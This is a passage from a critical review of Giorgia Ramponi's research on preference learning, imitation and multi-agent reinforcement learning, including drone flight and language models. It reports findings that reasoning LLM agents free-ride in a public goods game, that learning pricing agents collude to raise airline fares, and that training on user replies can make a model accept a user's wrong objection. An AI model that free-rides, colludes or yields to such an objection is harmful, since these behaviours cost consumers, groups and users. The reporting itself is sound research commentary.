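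The sepsis simulator is closest to the intended use. It has 1,440 patient states and three treatments that can each be on or off, and the learner had 10,000 recorded episodes. A clinician could plausibly answer 225 questions, and they would concern simulated patients, which may help where access to real records is restricted. But no clinician took part; in all five environments, a program answered the questions by looking up the true reward, which for sepsis was +1 for survival and −1 for death. If the model of the dynamics is poor, real clinicians would also have to judge simulated patients that may behave in ways no real patient does.

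The advantage over OPRL can also be small. With 30 comparisons and records of a HalfCheetah robot that moved at random, Sim-OPRL scored 49 and OPRL with uncertain pairs scored 47, a difference well within the margin of error. With records from much better policies, the scores were 80 and 72. Users also have to set the strength of the penalties themselves, because the theory gives no values that anyone could calculate in practice.

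### Demonstrations first, preferences second

Sim-OPRL uses records only to learn the dynamics, but records produced by an expert also show roughly what to do. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) used such records for both purposes in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which the Hasler grant funded. Their method imitates demonstrations first and then refines the result with human preferences. OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT in this order, but theorists had analysed the two stages only separately.

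Their algorithm, BRIDGE, starts with behavioural cloning on n demonstrations. It then keeps only policies within a certain radius of the cloned policy, meaning those that would produce similar trajectories with similar probabilities. The radius is measured in Hellinger distance, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. It shrinks like 1/√n, and in the theory, it is large enough that the expert's policy very probably lies inside.

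From then on, BRIDGE searches only the policies within the boundary. In each round it picks the two whose comparison would be most informative, runs both, receives a judgement of which trajectory is better, and discards policies that can no longer be the best. As in Ramponi's 2020 work on observing learners, the score is a weighted sum of features given to the learner in advance.

Macuglia and colleagues prove that the regret (total shortfall) after T rounds of questions is at most on the order of

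√T · √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(np)

leaving out constants and further logarithms. Here p is the smallest probability with which the expert visits any state and action that she visits at all. For T = 100 and p = 0.01, the expression falls from about 18 with 100 demonstrations to about 2 with 10,000. With ever more demonstrations and a fixed number of rounds, it goes to zero.

That last result is less surprising than it may sound, because the proof assumes that the demonstrator already follows the best policy, as judged by the same preferences the learner asks about later. With sufficient demonstrations of that policy, cloning alone would be enough. In practice, a major reason to add preferences is that demonstrators don't follow the best policy, and the theorem does not cover that case.

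In one of the experiments, set in a small grid world, Macuglia and colleagues replaced some of the expert's actions with random ones and measured what share of policies stayed inside the boundary.

| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

More demonstrations narrow the search a great deal when the data is clean, but when one action in ten was corrupted, going from 80 demonstrations to 1,000 made almost no difference. The paper presents the boundary as a way to keep the agent from trying dangerous policies, but in this test ten demonstrations (top row) ruled out practically nothing.

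In the main experiments, BRIDGE had lower regret than cloning alone or preference learning alone on all four tasks (two small problems and two simulated robots), with between 2 and 30 demonstrations. A program again generated the preferences from the true reward. BRIDGE did about as well as preference learning alone when the radius was too large, while a radius that was too small excluded the best policies, which further feedback could not recover.

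In the robot experiments, the researchers had to depart from the theory because they couldn't search through infinitely many policies. They made a list of candidate policies by adding small or large amounts of noise to the cloned policy, measured distance by average features, and assumed the dynamics were known. The results support the general idea of searching near the demonstrations but don't test the theorem itself.

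### Human judgements of a drone's flying

A real person answered the questions in a project with Davide Scaramuzza's robotics group, also at the University of Zurich. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (earlier titled *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*), Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a small four-rotor drone to fly consecutive vertical loops called powerloops. They trained it in a simulator, where the person compared pairs of short clips.

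Their method, REC, trains five neural networks to estimate the reward at each moment. Adding up the networks' average estimates gives a clip a mean score μ, and their disagreement gives it a spread σ. In place of the logistic formula, REC uses

P(A ≻ B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Take mean scores of 2 and 1 again. If each has a spread of 0.2, REC predicts that the person will prefer A with near certainty. If each has a spread of 3, the probability is only 59%. An ambiguous pair therefore distorts the reward less.

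REC also adds a random bonus to the reward wherever the networks disagree, which leads the drone to explore there. Before each round of retraining, it resets the network that did worst at predicting the newest answers.

Merk and colleagues first tested this with 1,000 simulated comparisons, which a program generated from a hand-written reward for powerloops. A policy trained directly on that reward scored 432. REC scored 382, or 88% of that, and the standard preference method scored 239, or 55%. These scores are averages over three runs and varied widely, with standard deviations between 81 and 191.

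It is less clear how much each part contributes. On the drone, the new formula alone raised the score from 239 to 281, adding the bonus lowered it to 154, and adding the resets raised it to 382. Merk and colleagues credit the formula and the bonus with the largest individual gains. That fits their second test, on a simulated walking robot, but on the drone the largest gain came from adding the resets. Each version was run three times, so even this ordering could be due to chance.

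Next, one person gave 1,000 usable answers. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. This person had also written the reward formula, but their answers matched it on only 60.7% of the pairs, leaving out ties, where chance would give 50%. Merk and colleagues conclude that the formula misses things a viewer cares about, such as smoothness and timing. They may well be right, but inconsistent answers could also explain the low agreement. There was no second annotator, and REC selects some pairs because its networks' predictions for them differ, so many were probably close calls. The annotator also saw the clips from a limited viewpoint and could not see how much energy the drone used.

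The policy trained on these answers flew powerloops on a real 220-gram drone without further training, as did the policies trained on simulated preferences and on the hand-written reward. The team then used only human preferences to train a vertical figure of eight, for which they had no hand-written reward, and the real drone flew that too. This is good evidence that comparisons can teach a new manoeuvre. Merk and colleagues add that non-experts could specify skills this way, but this is still untested because their powerloop annotator was an expert in the task.

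### Learning from what users write next

Collecting comparisons takes people's time, but users of language models already give a kind of feedback when they complain about an answer or ask for a change. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, including Pásztor, Krause and Ramponi, train models directly on those messages, without comparisons or a separate reward model.

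The method relies on the fact that a model can often correct itself once it has read the user's reply. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The researchers take an answer the user has already replied to, show the model the original request together with the reply, and compute how probable each token of the old answer is now. The training signal for a token is

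log(probability with the reply / probability without it)

A token whose probability drops from 0.4 to 0.1 gets a score of −1.39, and training makes it less likely. One that rises from 0.4 to 0.8 gets +0.69. In one of their examples, a user wants a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and objects. The objection lowers the scores of the extra words, and the model learns to leave them out next time without being told.

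Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions about users and models, the signal for a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward for it minus a normalising term. Training would then increase that reward without anyone having estimated it.

They trained four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on about 50,000 user replies from 14,000 real conversations in WildChat, a public collection. The largest gain was for Qwen3-4B, whose win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 37.9% to 46.1%. Its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly, from 9.0 to 7.8. The other three models improved by at most 2.6 points on any benchmark and declined on none.

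The people in these conversations were real, but they were replying to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, older OpenAI models, rather than to the models being trained. The researchers acknowledge that this biases the training signal, but the models still improved. If a user wrongly rejects a correct answer and the model accepts the objection, the same calculation will also push the model towards the mistake. The team used simulated users again to test whether a model could adapt to one person's tastes over a series of conversations.

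## Learning among several agents, and her public statements on AI, 2024 to 2026

With Till Freihaut, Ramponi studied which reward functions explain a Nash equilibrium, a question she had left out of her thesis. In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) found that observing several agents at an equilibrium leaves a kind of ambiguity that does not arise with a single expert. The paper was a spotlight at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

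Their main example is the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare, and it takes both of them to catch a stag. The game has two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. If the observer sees both hunt stag, a reward function explains this when neither hunter would do better by switching to hare while the other keeps hunting stag. The rewards when the other hunter hunts hare can be anything. The table shows one hunter's rewards in the original game and in two others that fit the same observation.

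| Own choice, other's choice | Original | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hare, stag | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Hare, hare | 1 | −1 | −10 |

In the first alternative, hunting stag is better whatever the other hunter does, so the equilibrium in which both hunt hare disappears. In the second, new equilibria appear in which one hunts stag and the other hunts hare. With one agent, all optimal policies for a given reward are equally good, but with two hunters the observer can infer a different game.

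Freihaut and Ramponi's remedy is to give each agent a bonus for randomness (entropy), with weight λ. If the other hunter chooses stag with probability q, a hunter's own probability p of choosing stag then satisfies

λ log(p / (1 − p)) = q(A − B) + (1 − q)(C − D)

where A and B are the rewards for stag and hare when the other hunts stag, and C and D are the same rewards when the other hunts hare. The right side is how much more stag pays on average. In the original game with λ = 1, both hunters choose stag 94% of the time, and each side of the equation is about 2.76. The first alternative gives 1.94 on the right and the second 0.54, so the observer can rule out both.

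This narrows the set of possible rewards but does not determine them. If A − B were 2.9 and C − D were 0.6, the equation would still hold, and stag would again be better whatever the other hunter did. Freihaut and Ramponi show that, in general, behaviour reveals only an action's average reward over what the other agents do. Their stag hunt example narrows the rewards further by assuming that the hunters have the same rewards but different, known values of λ, which gives two equations.

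Freihaut and Ramponi also state that the bonus makes the equilibrium unique. In the stag hunt, this is true only if the bonus is large enough. With λ = 0.2, there is one equilibrium where both hunters almost always choose stag and another where they do so less than 1% of the time. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, any positive λ makes the equilibrium unique.

### Exploiting a cloned player

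An alternative is to ignore the rewards and copy the equilibrium play directly. In 2023 Ramponi had studied this approach in mean-field games, which have infinitely many players. From 2025 she studied it in games with a few players, working with Freihaut, Geist, and Luca Viano and Volkan Cevher of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne.

A small game between a guard and a thief illustrates the difficulty. In the first round, the thief decides whether to enter a museum. If she stays outside, nobody scores. If she enters, the guard chooses in each of the next ten rounds whether to watch the left door or the right one. Only one door matters, and whenever he watches the other, the thief wins a point from him. An expert guard knows which door matters, so an expert thief gains nothing by entering and stays outside.

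Now a learner clones both players from a thousand expert games. The clones score zero against each other, just as the experts did. But the guard never chooses a door in the recorded games. If the cloned guard picks at random, a thief who enters wins five points on average, so the Nash gap is 5. A million more games outside the museum would not help. Neither would knowing the dynamics, because the learner cannot tell from them which door matters.

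*Learning Equilibria from Data* measures this danger with a concentrability coefficient. For each player, it takes the largest value over all states s of

(how often s occurs when that player deviates) / (how often s occurs in the expert data)

and adds up the two players' results. The deviating player uses a best response to the other's clone, but the ratio counts the states she would reach against the other's expert policy. If the expert thief entered in 1% of the recorded games, the thief's ratio would be 100. In the example it is infinite.

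The paper proves that the Nash gap of behavioural cloning is at most proportional to this coefficient divided by the square root of the number of recorded games. A coefficient 100 times as large can therefore require 10,000 times as much data. If the coefficient is infinite, no method that uses only recorded data can guarantee a small gap, even with unlimited data and known dynamics. Single-agent imitation does not have this problem because there is no opponent to steer the imitator into unfamiliar states.

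That left open whether recorded data would be enough if no sensible player would visit the missing states. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2026, showed that it would not be. Suppose the thief now loses a point whenever the guard watches the right door and wins three when he watches the wrong one. If she enters against an expert guard, she loses ten points, so no best response to the expert involves entering. Against a guard who picks at random, she wins ten points on average.

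The relevant coefficient therefore has to cover best responses to every policy the learner might produce, including bad ones. Freihaut and colleagues call this larger coefficient C_max and prove that any method limited to recorded data needs at least on the order of C_max/ε² samples in the worst case to reach a Nash gap of ε. Behavioural cloning needs at most about C_max²/ε², ignoring the size of the game, so a better algorithm could improve only the factors other than ε.

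### Asking the expert

The coefficient disappears if the learner can ask the experts what they would do in any state it reaches. In the museum example, the learner can send a thief inside and ask the expert guard which door to watch. The hard part is finding the states where asking is worthwhile.

*Learning Equilibria from Data* proposes two methods. MAIL-BRO uses an oracle that returns the best response to any policy, and queries the experts in states that this response visits. MURMAIL needs no oracle. It trains an opponent to reach the states where the learned policy differs most from the expert's, queries the expert there and corrects the learned policy. A later method by Freihaut and colleagues, MAIL-WARM, first learns how to reach each state at each time step while the other player follows the expert policy. It then records the expert's choices along these routes and trains a policy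 to imitate them.

| Method | Growth in expert queries | Effect of halving the error |
|---|---|---|
| MAIL-BRO | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times as many |
| MURMAIL | 1/ε⁸ | 256 times as many |
| MAIL-WARM | 1/ε² | 4 times as many |

MAIL-WARM's rate in ε is the best possible, but its bound also grows with the cube of the number of states, the cube of the number of actions and the seventh power of the game's length. With 72 states and four actions, the first two factors multiply to about 24 million. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual requirement may be much lower in practice. It is harder to avoid the need for an expert who can give equilibrium answers about situations that the expert would never get into.

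*Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) addresses games with too many states to treat one by one. Ramponi's Starting Grant helped fund the paper, which appeared at ICML 2026, another major machine-learning conference. It describes states and actions by features and assumes that rewards and dynamics are linear in them. A clone can then act sensibly in a state it has never seen if the features resemble those of states in the data. A coefficient for features replaces C_max and is never larger, and it can be much smaller. Halving the error still takes about four times as many demonstrations.

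But good features are hard to find. If every state had the same features, the coefficient would be as small as possible, but the features could not describe any interesting game. Viano and colleagues tried three sets of features in a 3-by-3 grid where two agents race to a goal. With two of the sets, cloning reproduced the training data perfectly but still had a large Nash gap. Their interactive method succeeded with both sets.

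They then built a version with neural networks and used perfect game solvers as the experts. In Tic-Tac-Toe, players trained by cloning alone remained exploitable, while the interactive version reduced the Nash gap. Connect4 is too large to calculate the gap exactly, so they measured how often the learnt first player won.

| Opponent in Connect4 | Interactive method | Cloning alone |
|---|---|---|
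| Approximate best response | 21% | 0% |
| Solver, noise level 1 | 32% | 0% |
| Solver, noise level 2 | 60% | 5% |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 81% | 21% |
| Solver, noise level 4 | 92% | 40% |
| Solver, noise level 5 | 97% | 54% |

The improvement is large, but a policy that wins only 21% of its games against an opponent trained to beat it is still far from equilibrium, because a perfect first player can always force a win in Connect4.

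In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) object that, in practice, users cannot check whether cloning is safe, because nobody can compute the concentrability coefficient in general. Viano and colleagues leave estimating it to future work. Bergerault, who has since moved to the University of Zurich, and his co-authors also give a cooperative game in which a learner visits every state exactly as often as the experts but takes the wrong actions, and so has a Nash gap of at least 1.67/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this lower bound is about 17, and the largest possible gap is 20.

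They also prove that computing the smallest Nash gap a learner could have, given how far its behaviour is from the experts', is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium from scratch. This holds even for one-shot, two-player games with known rewards.

Their positive result concerns experts with dominant strategies, which are best whatever the others do. With n players and a cloning error of ε, the Nash gap is then at most 2nε/(1 − γ)². For two players, γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01, that bound is 4 out of a possible 20. Requiring dominant strategies is demanding, and the museum example doesn't qualify because staying outside is best against an expert guard but not against a careless one. For other games, Bergerault and colleagues add a term for how sharply a player's best response changes when the others change slightly, but that term still has to be worked out for each game.

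### Language models in a public goods game

Ramponi also took part in a study of whether language models cooperate when nobody has trained them to. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game, a standard test of cooperation in economics. In each round, every agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally among the members of the group. An agent in a group of N that contributes c tokens receives

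20 − c + 1.6 × (total contributions) / N

In a group of seven, each token an agent contributes earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns 0.23 to that agent, so each agent does best by giving nothing, even though the group does best if everyone gives everything.

Before contributing, each agent also chooses between two groups. In one, members can spend tokens from a further allowance of 20 to reward others (one token adds one) or punish them (one token removes three). Each agent ends the round with 52 tokens if all contribute fully and spend nothing on sanctions, and with 40 if nobody contributes. The table gives averages over five runs, except for the two models marked with an asterisk, which were run once. Free riders are agents that gave five tokens or fewer.

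| Model | Average contribution | Free riders | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort* | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview* | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

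The top four are conventional models, and the rest are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People in the 2006 experiment that the game is based on contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate. The two groups of models clearly differ, but reasoning may not be the cause, because the models also differ in their training. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is o3-mini at its three reasoning settings, where the average contribution rose with more reasoning, from 9.3 to 12.6. The highest setting also had the most free riders and the lowest earnings, though these results come from a single run.

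The prompts deliberately gave the agents no goal. One o1-mini agent explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is correct. The results may therefore depend as much on which goal a model assumes as on whether it can cooperate. The team ran the models between January and March 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

### Setting incentives and fixing prices

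If agents left to themselves do not serve the common good, somebody can try to change the rules. *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues, 2024) studies a leader who sets the rules and followers who then do what is best for themselves. For example, a government might choose tax rates while households with different preferences decide how much to work and spend. The leader has to predict how the followers' best policies will change with the rules. The paper's algorithm, HPGD, estimates this from observed behaviour alone, without knowing how the followers learn, and adjusts the rules step by step to benefit the leader. An entropy bonus again ensures that each follower has a single best policy, which changes smoothly with the rules. Thoma and colleagues prove that the method approaches a point where small changes bring no further improvement,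 though other rules may be better overall. They tested it on tax design and on bonuses that steer other agents.

Agents can also cooperate at other people's expense. In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024) simulated airlines that sell a fixed number of seats before departure. They scored collusion on a scale from 0, for competitive profits, to 1, for joint monopoly profits. Two common learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, learnt to keep prices above the competitive level, although theory predicts that collusion should collapse in this setting. On the last day no airline can punish a rival for undercutting it, so both cut prices, which removes the threat of punishment on the day before, and so on back to the start. But the algorithms met the same opponent over many simulated sales periods and learnt to punish price cuts. Collusion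 survived most changes to the algorithms' settings, but the agents competed when Friedrich and colleagues deliberately made the learning targets unstable.

### Lecture and magazine article

The University of Zurich's *Inaugural lecture by Giorgia Ramponi* (2024) announced her lecture "Learning to Act: Reinforcement Learning and the Future of Decision-Making" for 18 November 2024. She was to introduce sequential decision-making in fields such as robotics and finance, discuss the limits and promise of current reinforcement learning, and present some solutions.

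Ramponi addresses cooperation more directly in a magazine article, *How AI Learns From Us and From Each Other*. She says her team aims for agents that behave safely, efficiently and in line with human intentions. She points out that qualities such as comfort, fairness and trustworthiness are hard to turn into a reward, and suggests that people guide the learning through examples and preferences instead. The article does not discuss regulation or catastrophic risks from AI.

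She writes that her team's imitation method uses expert guidance only when needed and lets agents learn cooperative strategies much faster. This summary is generous, because MAIL-WARM queries the expert at every step of the games it plays to collect data, and the main theorems concern zero-sum games, in which players have nothing to gain from cooperating.

Ramponi also writes that stronger reasoning sometimes led to less cooperation in her team's tests of language models, and concludes that "intelligence alone does not guarantee collaboration". The public goods study supports this, since o1-preview and o1-mini free-rode in most of their decisions. She does not claim that more reasoning generally makes models less cooperative, and the study does not show it. She adds that collaboration "must be intentionally cultivated", which fits less well with her own work on prices, where simulated airlines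 learnt to cooperate with each other although nobody had trained them to, which raised fares.
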